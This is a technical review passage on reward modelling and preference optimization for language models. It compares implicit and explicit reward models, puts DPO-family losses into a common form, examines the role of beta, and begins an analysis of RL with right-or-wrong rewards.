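Two differently worded answers with the same final hidden state therefore get the same explicit reward, but they can get different implicit rewards.

Both models can minimize the same Bradley–Terry loss. Researchers usually compare them by accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher reward. A tie counts as half, so guessing scores 50%.

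### Early evidence of a gap

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of reward model on one of three preference datasets, starting from language models with 2 or 7 billion parameters. They then tested them on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments on the same dataset and in over 90% of those on other datasets. Across five settings where the test data came from a different dataset, the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most.

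This modest gap had a larger effect on further training. Lin and colleagues used each reward model to label new answers for two more rounds of DPO on a 2-billion-parameter model. They measured how often a judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4's, adjusting for length. This rate rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with labels from the explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with labels from the implicit one.

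Other comparisons are harder to interpret. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, the implicit reward of a DPO-trained Llama model scored 55.4, while several explicit reward models scored between 61.9 and 70.0. These models have different developers and training data, so the gap may not be due to whether the reward is implicit or explicit.

### Tracing a paraphrase through both models

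*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains the gap by examining how one training step changes the reward of an answer outside the training data. For example, suppose a prompt asks whether someone agrees with a statement, and people prefer "yes" to "no". We train on that pair and test on "certainly" against "nope". Each answer is a single token, $\beta$ is 1, and the hidden states stay fixed during training.

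Suppose the first number in the explicit model's hidden state tracks agreement and the second tracks wording. Training on "yes" and "no" gives a head of $u = (2, 0)$. For the implicit model, training raises the final layer's score for "yes" by 2 and lowers its score for "no" by 2. The scores for "certainly" and "nope" do not change, because neither word appears in the training pair.

| Answer | Hidden state | Explicit reward | Probability before and after | Implicit reward |
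|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | (1, 0) | 2 | 40% → 92.1% | 0.83 |
| no | (−1, 0) | −2 | 40% → 1.7% | −3.17 |
| certainly | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.6 | 10% → 3.1% | −1.17 |
| nope | (−0.8, 0.6) | −1.6 | 10% → 3.1% | −1.17 |

Both models separate the training pair by 4, so both have a loss of 0.018. On the new pair, the explicit model scores "certainly" higher by 3.2, while the implicit model scores both answers equally. The implicit reward of "certainly" has fallen from 0 to −1.17, even though it means the same as the preferred answer, "yes". Probabilities must sum to 1, so part of the probability that "yes" gained came from "certainly".

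The implicit model could have represented the right ranking. If training had also raised the score of "certainly" by 1.6 and lowered that of "nope" by 1.6, the loss on the training pair would be the same, and the implicit rewards would match the explicit ones up to a constant. Gradient descent does not find this solution because the loss on the training pair does not depend on those two scores. So even if an auditor proves that two methods share an optimum, the methods may reach different solutions among the many that fit a finite dataset. Which solution each method reaches depends on its parameterization, meaning how the model's parameters determine the reward.

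Razin and colleagues prove the tie in general, under three main assumptions: the hidden states are fixed, every training answer is one token long, and both models can fit the training pairs perfectly. The implicit model's accuracy on one-token answers that never appear in the training data is then exactly 50% at every step of training. The explicit model eventually ranks a new pair correctly if the direction that best separates the training answers also separates the new ones, which depends on the hidden states. If the hidden state of "certainly" had resembled that of "no", the explicit model would have ranked the pair wrongly.

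For longer answers, they derive the effect of one small training step, still with fixed hidden states. The explicit reward of a new answer $\bar{y}$ to a prompt $\bar{x}$ changes in proportion to

$$h(\bar{x},\bar{y}) \cdot \big[h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\big]$$

so it rises if the new answer's hidden state is more closely aligned with that of the preferred answer. For the implicit reward, every token $a$ in the new answer interacts with every token $b$ in the training answers. Each interaction is a dot product of hidden states multiplied by a coefficient:

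$$\rho = \mathbf{1}[a = b] - p(a) - q(b) + \sum_t p(t)\,q(t)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the model's next-token probabilities at the positions of $b$ and $a$, and the first term is 1 if the tokens match and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model gives "yes" and "certainly" a probability of 50% each at both positions. The coefficient is then 0.5 if the tokens match and −0.5 if they differ. Training on a preferred answer that contains "yes" can therefore lower the reward of a similar answer that contains "certainly". The sign is reversed for rejected answers, so training on one can raise the reward of its paraphrase.

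### Accuracy on reworded answers and new subjects

To test this, Razin and colleagues trained all the parameters, including those that produce the hidden states. In a controlled experiment, they used prompts asking whether a language model agreed with a statement. The preferred answers expressed agreement in phrases such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and the rejected answers expressed disagreement. Both reward models ranked these answers perfectly, even for new prompts. On paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly", the explicit model's accuracy stayed at 100%, while the implicit model's fell to about 2%. That is far below chance, so training had reversed the ranking. The experiment used only two paraphrases each for agreement and disagreement, so the exact figure may depend on the choice of phrases.

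A larger experiment used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained both kinds of reward model on 2,000 chat comparisons or 1,000 mathematics comparisons. Both kinds fitted the training data about equally well, with accuracy above 99%. The table gives their average accuracy on new pairs of answers.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
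| Chat | Chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same mathematics dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The fifth row best supports the proposed mechanism. The two models were equally accurate on the original dataset, but the implicit model's accuracy fell almost to chance on similar problems from another source. The chat results are less clear. The implicit model was less accurate throughout, but paraphrasing alone lowered its accuracy by 6.7 points and the explicit model's by 6.5, so it was hardly more sensitive to rewording. Razin and colleagues attribute its lower accuracy on ordinary chat to the same cause, because new chat answers also express familiar content in different words. This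 is plausible, but Lin and colleagues found no such gap on familiar data.

The implicit model did better when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code. Much of its lead came from one mathematics test, where it scored 73.7% and the explicit model scored 51.3%. Reliance on tokens does not explain this advantage, and the researchers leave the explanation to future work. A developer choosing between the two forms should therefore test both on the kind of shift the developer expects in use.

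Further tests on one 8-billion-parameter model count against two other explanations for the gap. An explicit model kept its advantage on chat even when it averaged all the hidden states in the middle of an answer, so the implicit reward's dependence on those possibly misleading states doesn't seem to explain the gap. Removing the reference policy from the implicit reward did not close the gap either.

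A third kind of reward model sets the reward to the probability that the language model replies "Yes" when asked whether an answer is good. It scored 91.8% on the second mathematics dataset, where the implicit model scored 51.5%. This reward is also a token probability, but the token is always the same, so the answer's wording affects the reward only through the hidden state.

### Why training in two stages can win

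In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that RLHF's two-stage training and DPO have the same optima for any amount of preference data. The proof assumes exact optimization, a policy class that includes the best policy, and a reward model that can express exactly the rewards that policies can express. The reward model learns only from the same data, so it cannot add information about people's preferences.

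Even so, two-stage training did better in their experiments on summarizing Reddit posts. To make the comparison fair, both methods used the DPO loss, the same starting model, and the same hyperparameters. The direct method trained on human preference pairs. The two-stage method fitted an explicit reward model to those pairs, sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, and trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Its win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher across a range of dataset sizes.

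Swamy and colleagues argue that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, and that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions. Two-stage training first finds a simple reward and then considers only policies that are optimal for it, whereas DPO has to search all policies. The one-to-one match between rewards and policies doesn't remove this difference, because we can compute a policy's implicit reward by taking logarithms, but finding the best policy for a reward requires reinforcement learning.

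If the two-stage method does better because judging a summary is easier than writing one, its advantage should disappear when writing is no harder than judging. Two experiments tested this. With two-word summaries, the method gained only about one percentage point. It gained nothing when the preferences came from ROUGE-L, a metric that counts how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a reference summary. Judging well by this metric would require the reference summaries, and a model that could produce them could also write high-scoring summaries by copying them.

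Razin and colleagues dispute a related explanation, that implicit reward models rank answers poorly because they must also learn to generate good ones. They prove that an implicit reward can score every correct answer higher than every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$, while the policy's chance of producing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If $\delta = \beta$, that factor is about 2.7, so a policy that succeeds once in a million attempts could learn to rank every correct answer above every incorrect one and still succeed fewer than three times in a million.

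The proof constructs such a policy but does not show that training produces it, so the paper also reports an experiment with reward models trained to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Finding such a route is believed to be much harder than checking one. The implicit model ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly and the explicit model 98.0%, yet the implicit model's policy produced no valid route in one attempt at each of 1,200 networks.

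This is good evidence that ranking does not require generation, at least on this task. It does not refute the argument about the quality of trained policies, where Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generation may contribute and suggest that reliance on tokens may be another cause. The ROUGE-L result fits both explanations, because a model that relies on particular words is at little disadvantage when the metric counts words. The two-word result fits the difficulty explanation better, since the proof about tokens applies even to one-word answers. However, very short summaries may reuse so many words that few test answers are really new.

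### Reading step rewards from a model trained on outcomes

The same problem arises when developers want to reward individual steps of a solution. Having people label each step is expensive. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) proposed training an implicit reward model only on whether final answers are correct, then using each step's share of the total as its reward. The method beat baselines on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and adding step labels did not improve it further.

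An identity supports this use of the total. Let $V_t$ be the sum of the implicit reward's first $t$ terms. Then

$$e^{V_t/\beta} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y)/\beta} \,\big|\, x, y_{\le t}\big]$$

where the average is over ways in which the reference policy could complete the answer. If the model gives the right reward to every completion, the partial sums reflect how promising the solution is so far. But the identity holds for any policy that gives zero probability to whatever the reference policy never produces, even an untrained one. It therefore cannot show that the rewards are right.

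The training loss depends only on the total reward for each sampled solution. Suppose a solution has three steps, the second is wrong, and the model assigns a total reward of −3. Step rewards of 0, −3 and 0 give a loss of 0.049, and so do −1, −1 and −1, although only the first set locates the error. The two sets imply different rewards for other solutions that begin the same way, and the training data may not include those solutions.

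*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these step rewards are reliable. It also proposed a repair, IPVRM, which keeps the log-probability ratio but changes what it learns to predict. IPVRM averages the ratio over the tokens so far and learns to predict from every partial solution whether the final answer will be correct.

The table shows how well the models found errors in solutions written in an unfamiliar format, measured by F1. This score is out of 100 and is lowered by both missed errors and false alarms. The table also shows average accuracy on mathematics problems after reinforcement learning. PRIME keeps updating an implicit reward model, trained on outcomes, during that reinforcement learning.

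| Language model | Error-finding, outcome-trained | Error-finding, IPVRM | GRPO with final-answer rewards | PRIME | GRPO with IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 39.1 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 45.6 | 33.5 | 34.4 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 34.0 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 | 38.3 | 9.8 | 9.2 | 9.9 |

The gains from outcome-trained step rewards held up on both Qwen models, where PRIME beat GRPO with final-answer rewards, but not on either Llama model, where PRIME did worse. Outcome-trained rewards were still useful for choosing the best of several complete solutions, coming within half a point of IPVRM on three of the four language models. That task uses the total reward, which is the quantity their training constrains.

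IPVRM was better at finding errors in every case, though its advantage in reinforcement learning was small on the Llama models. It also adds length normalization and a margin, so the gain may not come entirely from training on partial solutions. A further test on the smallest model supports the view that the training target matters. When Gao and colleagues gave more weight to early parts of each solution, the error-finding score rose from 39.1 to 40.1, but accuracy at choosing complete solutions fell from 45.2% to 43.1%. Giving more weight to later parts lowered the error-finding score to 37.2 and raised accuracy to 46.5%.

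## Putting preference-optimization variants in a common form and comparing them

DPO scores each answer by the log of the ratio between its probability under the policy being trained and its probability under the reference policy, and trains the policy to score preferred answers higher than rejected ones. Later variants change the score, the loss function or the training stages. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by data, learning framework, constraint and model property. Writing the losses in one notation makes it easier to see which changes could lead to a different policy and which only change settings.

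### Five losses in one notation

Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, and let $\ell(z) = \log(1+e^{-z})$ be the logistic loss. SimPO, ORPO and ASFT don't use a reference policy. They use a length-normalized probability, $p = \pi(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer $y$. For example, if an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, then $\pi = 0.36$ and $p = 0.6$.

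| Method | Score $s$ | Loss for one pair |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | $\ell(\beta(s_w - s_l))$ |
| IPO | $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | $(s_w - s_l - \frac{1}{2\beta})^2$ |
| SimPO | $\log p$ | $\ell(\beta(s_w - s_l) - \gamma)$ |
| ORPO | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | $-\log p_w + \lambda\,\ell(s_w - s_l)$ |
| ASFT | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | $-\log p_w + \lambda\,[\ell(s_w) + \ell(-s_l)]$ |

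IPO keeps DPO's score but sets a finite target for the gap between the two answers' scores. SimPO averages the log-probability over tokens, so long answers do not score lower just because they are long, and adds a target margin $\gamma$ between the scores. ORPO uses the log-odds of $p$ as its score. It also adds $-\log p_w$ to the loss, which trains the model to imitate the preferred answer, so one training stage can replace supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training. ASFT keeps ORPO's score but evaluates each answer separately.

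This last change makes the alignment term, the part of the loss that $\lambda$ multiplies, depend on more than the gap between the two scores. Suppose the scores are 1 and −1. The alignment term is then 0.127 for ORPO and 0.627 for ASFT. If both scores rise by 3, ORPO's term stays at 0.127 because the gap is the same, but ASFT's rises to 2.145. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, call losses that depend only on the gap "pairwise" and the others "pointwise". DPO, IPO, SimPO and the alignment term of ORPO are pairwise. The pointwise losses are ASFT and three that use DPO's score: NCA, APO-Zero and Cal-DPO. Cal-DPO fits the label loosely, since one of its terms depends on the gap.

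The meaning of $\beta$ varies between sources. In the table it multiplies the score or sets IPO's target, but Tutunov and colleagues use it for the inverse of that quantity, and some software uses the name for ORPO's $\lambda$. Two experiments that both report $\beta = 0.1$ may therefore have different settings.

### The exact relation between ORPO and ASFT

With log-odds as the score, the logistic loss simplifies to $\ell(s) = -\log p$ and $\ell(-s) = -\log(1-p)$. ASFT's alignment term is therefore

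$$L_{\text{ASFT}} = -\log p_w - \log(1-p_l)$$

This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for a classifier that should accept the preferred answer and reject the other one. Gorbatovski and colleagues prove that ORPO's alignment term equals the same expression plus a correction:

$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = L_{\text{ASFT}} + \log\big[p_w(1-p_l) + p_l(1-p_w)\big]$$

Suppose $p_w = 0.6$ and $p_l = 0.4$. ASFT's term is $-\log 0.6 - \log 0.6 = 1.022$. The bracket is $0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52$, and adding its logarithm, −0.654, to ASFT's term gives 0.368 for ORPO's term. Computing ORPO's term directly gives the same value. The odds are 1.5 and 0.667, so their ratio is 2.25 and the term is $\log(1 + 1/2.25) = 0.368$.

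The bracket is the chance that the classifier accepts exactly one answer if it decides on each independently. ASFT's loss measures how likely the classifier is to get both decisions right, while ORPO's measures how likely it is to have accepted the right answer, given that it accepted exactly one.

Because the bracket is a probability, its logarithm is never positive, so ASFT's term is an upper bound on ORPO's. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that minimizing ASFT's loss automatically minimizes ORPO's. That is true in the limit where ASFT's term reaches zero, but reducing one term can increase the other. With $p_w = 0.02$ and $p_l = 0.0001$, ASFT's term is 3.91 and ORPO's is 0.005. Changing the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4 lowers ASFT's term to 1.022 but raises ORPO's to 0.368, so the methods are not equivalent even though the formula relates their losses exactly.

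ASFT's alignment term already contains $-\log p_w$, so the separate imitation term in the full loss repeats it. Gorbatovski and colleagues therefore proposed removing the imitation term and running supervised fine-tuning as a separate first stage, for both ASFT and ORPO.

### ΨPO and the family of convex losses

Azar and colleagues introduced IPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) as one case of a general objective called ΨPO:

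$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \text{ preferred to } y' \mid x)\big)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution that the comparison answer $y'$ is drawn from, and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function of a probability. If $\Psi(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$ and the Bradley–Terry model holds, applying $\Psi$ to the probability that $y$ is preferred to $y'$ gives the reward of $y$ minus the reward of $y'$. The average reward of $y'$ depends only on the prompt, so ΨPO has the same optimum as RLHF.

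IPO uses $\Psi(q) = q$, so an answer's reward is its chance of beating a random alternative. This requires no model of preferences. Suppose a prompt has two answers, A and B, $\mu$ produces them equally often, and a share $q$ of people prefer A. A's chance of winning exceeds B's by $q - \frac{1}{2}$, so the best policy increases A's log-ratio over B by $(q - \frac{1}{2})/\beta$. If everyone prefers A, this is $\frac{1}{2\beta}$, the target in the IPO loss.

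For the same data, DPO's optimum is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, where $q$ is the fraction of people who prefer A. When 73% prefer A, the optimum is about $1/\beta$ for DPO and $0.23/\beta$ for IPO, so DPO's is 4.3 times as large. When 99% prefer A, it is 9.4 times as large. Because this ratio varies, no single change of $\beta$ makes the two methods agree on every pair.

IPO belongs to both ΨPO and the convex-loss family of Tang and colleagues, but the two families differ. In Tang and colleagues' family, developers minimize a convex function of the scaled gap $\beta\rho$, which can be any real number. In ΨPO, they maximize a function of a preference probability between 0 and 1, subject to an explicit KL penalty.

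Raheja and Pochhi confuse the two in their 2026 survey. They credit "ΨPO" to Azar and colleagues but define it as a convex function of the scaled gap, which is the family of Tang and colleagues. The original ΨPO does not require convexity, and the log-odds function that links it to RLHF is not convex, because it curves downwards for probabilities below one half. Raheja and Pochhi also say that ΨPO avoids turning preferences into rewards through the Bradley–Terry model. This is true of Azar and colleagues' objective, which takes preference probabilities directly, but the survey's definition contains no such probabilities.

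### Recovering eight losses by choosing a prior

Tutunov and colleagues obtain their unified loss by replacing the reference policy in DPO with a general prior $\zeta$:

$$\ell\left(\alpha \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\zeta(y_w)} - \alpha \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\zeta(y_l)}\right)$$

The derivation follows that of DPO, starting from a reward objective with a KL penalty for moving away from the prior $\zeta$. Different choices of $\zeta$ turn the resulting loss into known methods. Using the reference policy gives DPO, and using the previous round's policy gives DICE, which repeats DPO in rounds. Dividing the reference policy by an exponential function of answer length gives R-DPO, which corrects for DPO's tendency to produce long answers.

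These three priors stay fixed while the policy trains, so the derivation applies, and each loss shares an optimum with a KL-penalized reward objective. The priors for the other five methods (SimPO, TDPO, TIS-DPO, SparsePO and an entropy-controlled DPO) contain the policy being trained. To recover SimPO, for example, Tutunov and colleagues set

$$\zeta(y) \propto \pi(y \mid x)^{1 - 1/|y|}\, e^{\pm\gamma/(2\alpha)}$$

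with a plus sign for preferred answers and a minus sign for rejected ones. Substituting this prior does give the SimPO loss, provided that no answer wins one comparison and loses another. But the derivation assumed a fixed prior, and this one changes at every training step. The two formulas are equal, but the argument does not show that SimPO optimizes a KL-penalized reward.

If the prior is allowed to depend on the policy, the framework excludes very little. For any score $s$, setting $\zeta = \pi e^{-s}$ makes $\log(\pi/\zeta)$ equal to $s$, so any logistic loss on a difference of scores fits, including ORPO's alignment term. Tutunov and colleagues, however, list ORPO among the methods that would need extra constraints.

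They also show that optimizing the prior together with the policy gives a loss at least as low as any fixed prior would. This is correct but does not suggest a better policy, because lowering $\zeta(y_w)$ reduces the loss even if the policy does not change.

Substitution is a cheap way to check whether one method really is a special case of another. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Preference Optimization*, propose a variant called P²O. It multiplies each answer's implicit reward $h$ by a ratio $c$, the answer's current probability divided by its probability in a recent snapshot of the policy. It then applies the logistic loss to $c_w h_w - c_l h_l$, with limits on how far $c$ can affect the result. A second variant, PKTO, measures rewards relative to a running average $z$ and uses

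$$c_w(h_w - z) - c_l(z - h_l)$$

when both answers have equal weight. The paper says that setting $z = 0$ recovers P²O exactly, but this gives $c_w h_w + c_l h_l$. With that sign, training would reward the model for making the rejected answer more likely. Changing the minus sign between the two terms to a plus would fix the problem, so the error may be only in the printed formula.

### Separating the training stages

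Gorbatovski and colleagues tested their proposed simplification on Llama 3.1 8B, using UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs. For one-stage training, they tried three learning rates, four values of $\lambda$, and one or two passes through the data. For two-stage training, they first fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers, then tried three lower learning rates, each for one pass. The table shows length-adjusted scores on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares each answer with a baseline model's.

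| Training | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|
| One stage | 14.8% | 14.5% |
| Two stages, imitation term kept | 13.4% | 11.4% |
| Two stages, alignment term only | 24.1% | 16.4% |

DPO scored 23.4%, so most of its lead over one-stage ORPO came from the training procedure. Anyone comparing the published versions would have attributed the whole 8.6-point gap to the loss. Two-stage ORPO still scored slightly below DPO on unadjusted AlpacaEval (17.8% against 20.0%) and on ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts (15.3% against 17.5%).

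ORPO and ASFT have no parameter like DPO's $\beta$, so Gorbatovski and colleagues added one that multiplies the log-odds. Setting $\beta = 1$ recovers the original alignment terms. Tuning $\beta$ at a fixed learning rate raised ORPO's AlpacaEval score by another 3.5 points and ASFT's by 8.3. On a summarization task, it raised ORPO's win rate by 7 points and ASFT's by 43.

### Eight methods under one protocol

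For the main comparison, Gorbatovski and colleagues used the same two training stages for all eight methods. They fine-tuned the chat models on about 208,000 conversations from the UltraChat dataset and then trained them on UltraFeedback. They trained the summarization model on Reddit data, using about 42,000 preferred summaries in the first stage and about 73,000 preference pairs in the second. For each method, they tried at least six values of $\beta$ over a range suited to that method (for example, 0.001 to 0.1 for DPO and 0.05 to 2 for ORPO), and usually four learning rates from $3 \times 10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total.

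The hyperparameter grids were not quite equal. On the 8B model, SimPO had only one learning rate, and DPO and IPO had three. NCA, which is not pairwise, had the most settings, with nine values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. More tuning therefore does not explain why the pairwise methods won.

The table shows each method's best result. The summarization scores come from GPT-4o, which compared a 3-billion-parameter model's summaries of 500 Reddit posts with reference summaries. The chat scores are from AlpacaEval 2. The mathematics scores are average accuracy over six benchmarks for Qwen 2.5 14B, which had its own training data and tuning grid.

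| Method | Type | Summaries, 3B | Chat, 3B | Chat, 8B | Mathematics, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2% | 11.4% | 26.8% | 32.8% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4% | 11.2% | 28.2% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6% | 10.6% | 27.7% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2% | 10.7% | 28.3% | 32.8% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6% | 10.4% | 23.2% | 30.8% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8% | 10.3% | 23.2% | 30.8% |
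| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4% | 10.6% | 23.2% | 31.0% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2% | 10.6% | 20.8% | 30.8% |

The methods all scored similarly on the summarization task, between 87% and 93%, up from 36% after supervised fine-tuning alone. With 500 posts, a score near 91% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the differences among the top seven could easily be noise.

On the 8B chat model, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one, by 5.1 points on average. To test whether this could be due to chance, Gorbatovski and colleagues compared all 70 ways of dividing the eight methods into two groups of four. The actual division gave the largest gap, so $p = 1/70 = 0.014$, the smallest value this test can produce. They got the same $p$-value for the unadjusted AlpacaEval score, ArenaHard and MT-Bench, another chat benchmark. On the 3B model, the unadjusted AlpacaEval score and ArenaHard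 also reached 0.014, with gaps of about 1.5 points, but the other two measures did not.

Within the pairwise group, the 8B scores range from 26.8% to 28.3%, with standard errors of about 0.8, so the four methods tie on this benchmark. ORPO had the highest single score but the lowest average when Gorbatovski and colleagues averaged each method's three best settings. Every pairwise method still beat every pointwise one on that average, so the gap between the groups does not depend on one lucky setting per method.

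The choice of score mattered much less than the form of the loss. ORPO and ASFT both use log-odds, yet they had the highest and lowest results on the 8B model. Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested two scores from other variants, AlphaPO and a forward-KL version of DPO, in both a pairwise and a pointwise loss. On Qwen 2.5 14B, the AlphaPO score reached 31.6% with the pairwise loss and 29.2% with the pointwise loss, while the forward-KL score reached 28.4% and 27.5%. These tests are better evidence than the comparison of eight published methods because only the form of the loss differs.

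The permutation test treats the eight methods as the sample, so its $p$-value does not account for how much a method's score would change with retraining. Judge models produced all the chat and summarization scores, and they may favour certain styles of answer. The mathematics results avoid this problem because programs can check the answers. All pairwise methods beat all pointwise ones at 14B, but the groups overlapped at 7B.

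All the experiments used fixed sets of preference pairs, so the ranking may not hold for methods that sample new answers during training. The ranking can also change when there is little data for the first stage. With 3% of the UltraChat conversations, ASFT beat ORPO and SimPO. With 10%, every method reached at least 95% of its full-dataset score.

### Why pairwise losses might do better

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to how the losses treat a prompt's average score. Adding a constant to both scores leaves a pairwise loss unchanged, so training does not directly push the average up or down. A pointwise loss usually falls if both scores shift in one direction. The model may then use some of its capacity to correct each prompt's average score instead of learning to rank harder pairs.

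They tested this idea on small networks with one to eight hidden units, averaging over 1,000 runs. Each network learned to rank two answers from their numerical scores. When the prompts had no bias, all the losses gave the same accuracy. When a constant was added to the scores of half the prompts, pairwise losses gave higher accuracy than pointwise losses. The gap was clear with three hidden units and disappeared above four. The pointwise losses also removed more of the bias, as expected if the explanation is right.

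This shows that the mechanism can produce such a gap, but the evidence that it does so in language models is weaker. Pairwise methods retained more prompt bias on the 8B model, while the pattern on the 3B model was mixed. The explanation predicts a gap only for tasks of intermediate difficulty, but Gorbatovski and colleagues give no independent measure of difficulty. Almost any pattern of gaps and ties would therefore fit the explanation unless someone classifies the tasks by difficulty before seeing the results.

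### When a change of β is really a change of step size

In DPO, $\beta$ determines how large the gap $\rho$ must become before the loss flattens out. It also multiplies the gradient, as Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \rho} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\rho), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

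At the start of training, $\rho$ is zero and the gradient is $-\beta/2$. Under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), halving $\beta$ therefore halves the first step, just as halving the learning rate would.

This can reverse the usual effect of $\beta$. A smaller $\beta$ should let the policy move further from the reference policy, because it moves the optimum further away. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter model using SGD with a fixed learning rate and several values of $\beta$. The final KL divergence per token was 0.54 at $\beta = 0.01$ and 0.83 at $\beta = 0.002$, but with much smaller values the policy barely moved because its steps were too small.

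A change of step size can look like a new method. Suppose someone divides the DPO loss by $\beta$ and gives the result a new name. The optimum is the same, but at $\beta = 0.01$ every gradient is 100 times larger. An experiment that used SGD with the same learning rate for both losses would be comparing DPO with itself at two step sizes.

Kruzhilov proposes this rescaled loss, with a constant subtracted, as a clearer way to write DPO rather than as a better method. Under SGD, training with this loss should follow the same path as DPO if its learning rate is multiplied by $\beta$. In experiments, the validation curves nearly coincided, and eight pairs of runs showed no significant difference on two benchmarks.

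The same problem affects IPO, which papers write as either $(\rho - \frac{1}{2\beta})^2$ or $(b\rho - 1)^2$. The two forms have the same optimum when $b = 2\beta$. At $\beta = 0.01$ the target is $\rho = 50$ for both, but the initial gradient is −100 for the first form and −0.04 for the second. Reducing $\beta$ makes the first gradient larger and the second smaller. Two papers could therefore report opposite effects of $\beta$ under SGD while using the same method.

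Such differences can't be detected from the loss value, because it depends only on the product $\beta\rho$. A policy with $\beta = 0.01$ and $\rho = 100$ has the same loss as one with $\beta = 0.02$ and $\rho = 50$. Kruzhilov trained a model with DPO on UltraFeedback using $\beta = 0.01$, then repeated the run with $\beta$ doubled and the learning rate halved. The two runs had almost identical validation losses, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three and their AlpacaEval scores by about 14 points. This 14-point difference is more than twice the gap that Gorbatovski and colleagues found between pairwise and pointwise methods on their 8B model, though the models and judges were different.

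Most developers use Adam or a similar optimizer, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. A constant factor such as $\beta$ then cancels, except when gradients are so small that a stabilizing constant in Adam's formula dominates. Kruzhilov estimates that gradients do not get that small for $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.2. Gorbatovski and colleagues used Adam, so a larger or smaller step size probably does not explain the 43 points that ASFT gained from tuning $\beta$. But even with Adam, $\beta$ determines where the loss flattens, so each method needs its own search for a good $\beta$.

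Papers that introduce a variant do not always do this. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, compare a new method for safety training with DPO, IPO and SafeDPO, a version of DPO that uses safety labels. In their main comparison, they tuned Suan's settings but ran the other methods with published defaults. They also varied $\beta$ for Suan, DPO and SafeDPO on one Llama model, and Suan was more helpful and refused fewer harmless requests at every value. This is stronger evidence for Suan, but equal values of $\beta$ do not make the methods' settings equivalent, because in Suan $\beta$ is the weight of a separate penalty for moving away from the reference policy and does not multiply the score.

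In their sweep, the quality of DPO's answers collapsed at $\beta = 0.01$. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments, the best value for DPO was 0.003 for chat on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.1 for mathematics on Qwen 2.5 7B. A default that works well for one paper's setup can therefore be more than 30 times too large for another's.

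## Finding the objective behind reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards

Unlike the preference methods compared so far, REINFORCE, rejection-sampling fine-tuning and GRPO train on new answers that the model generates and a program marks right or wrong. Davis and Recht proved that the differences between these methods change what they optimize, although their designers usually present the differences as ways to reduce noise. In simplified form, each method performs gradient ascent on a different increasing function of $p$, the probability that the model answers a prompt correctly.

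### One loop with three sets of weights

All three methods repeat the same four steps:

1. Sample $M$ answers to a prompt from the current policy.
2. Mark each answer right ($R_i = 1$) or wrong ($R_i = 0$).
3. Give each answer a weight $Z_i$.
4. Change the parameters by $\eta \, \frac{1}{M} \sum_i Z_i \nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x)$, where $\eta$ is the step size.

The gradient in the last step is the answer's score term. A positive weight on this term makes the answer more likely, and a negative weight makes it less likely.

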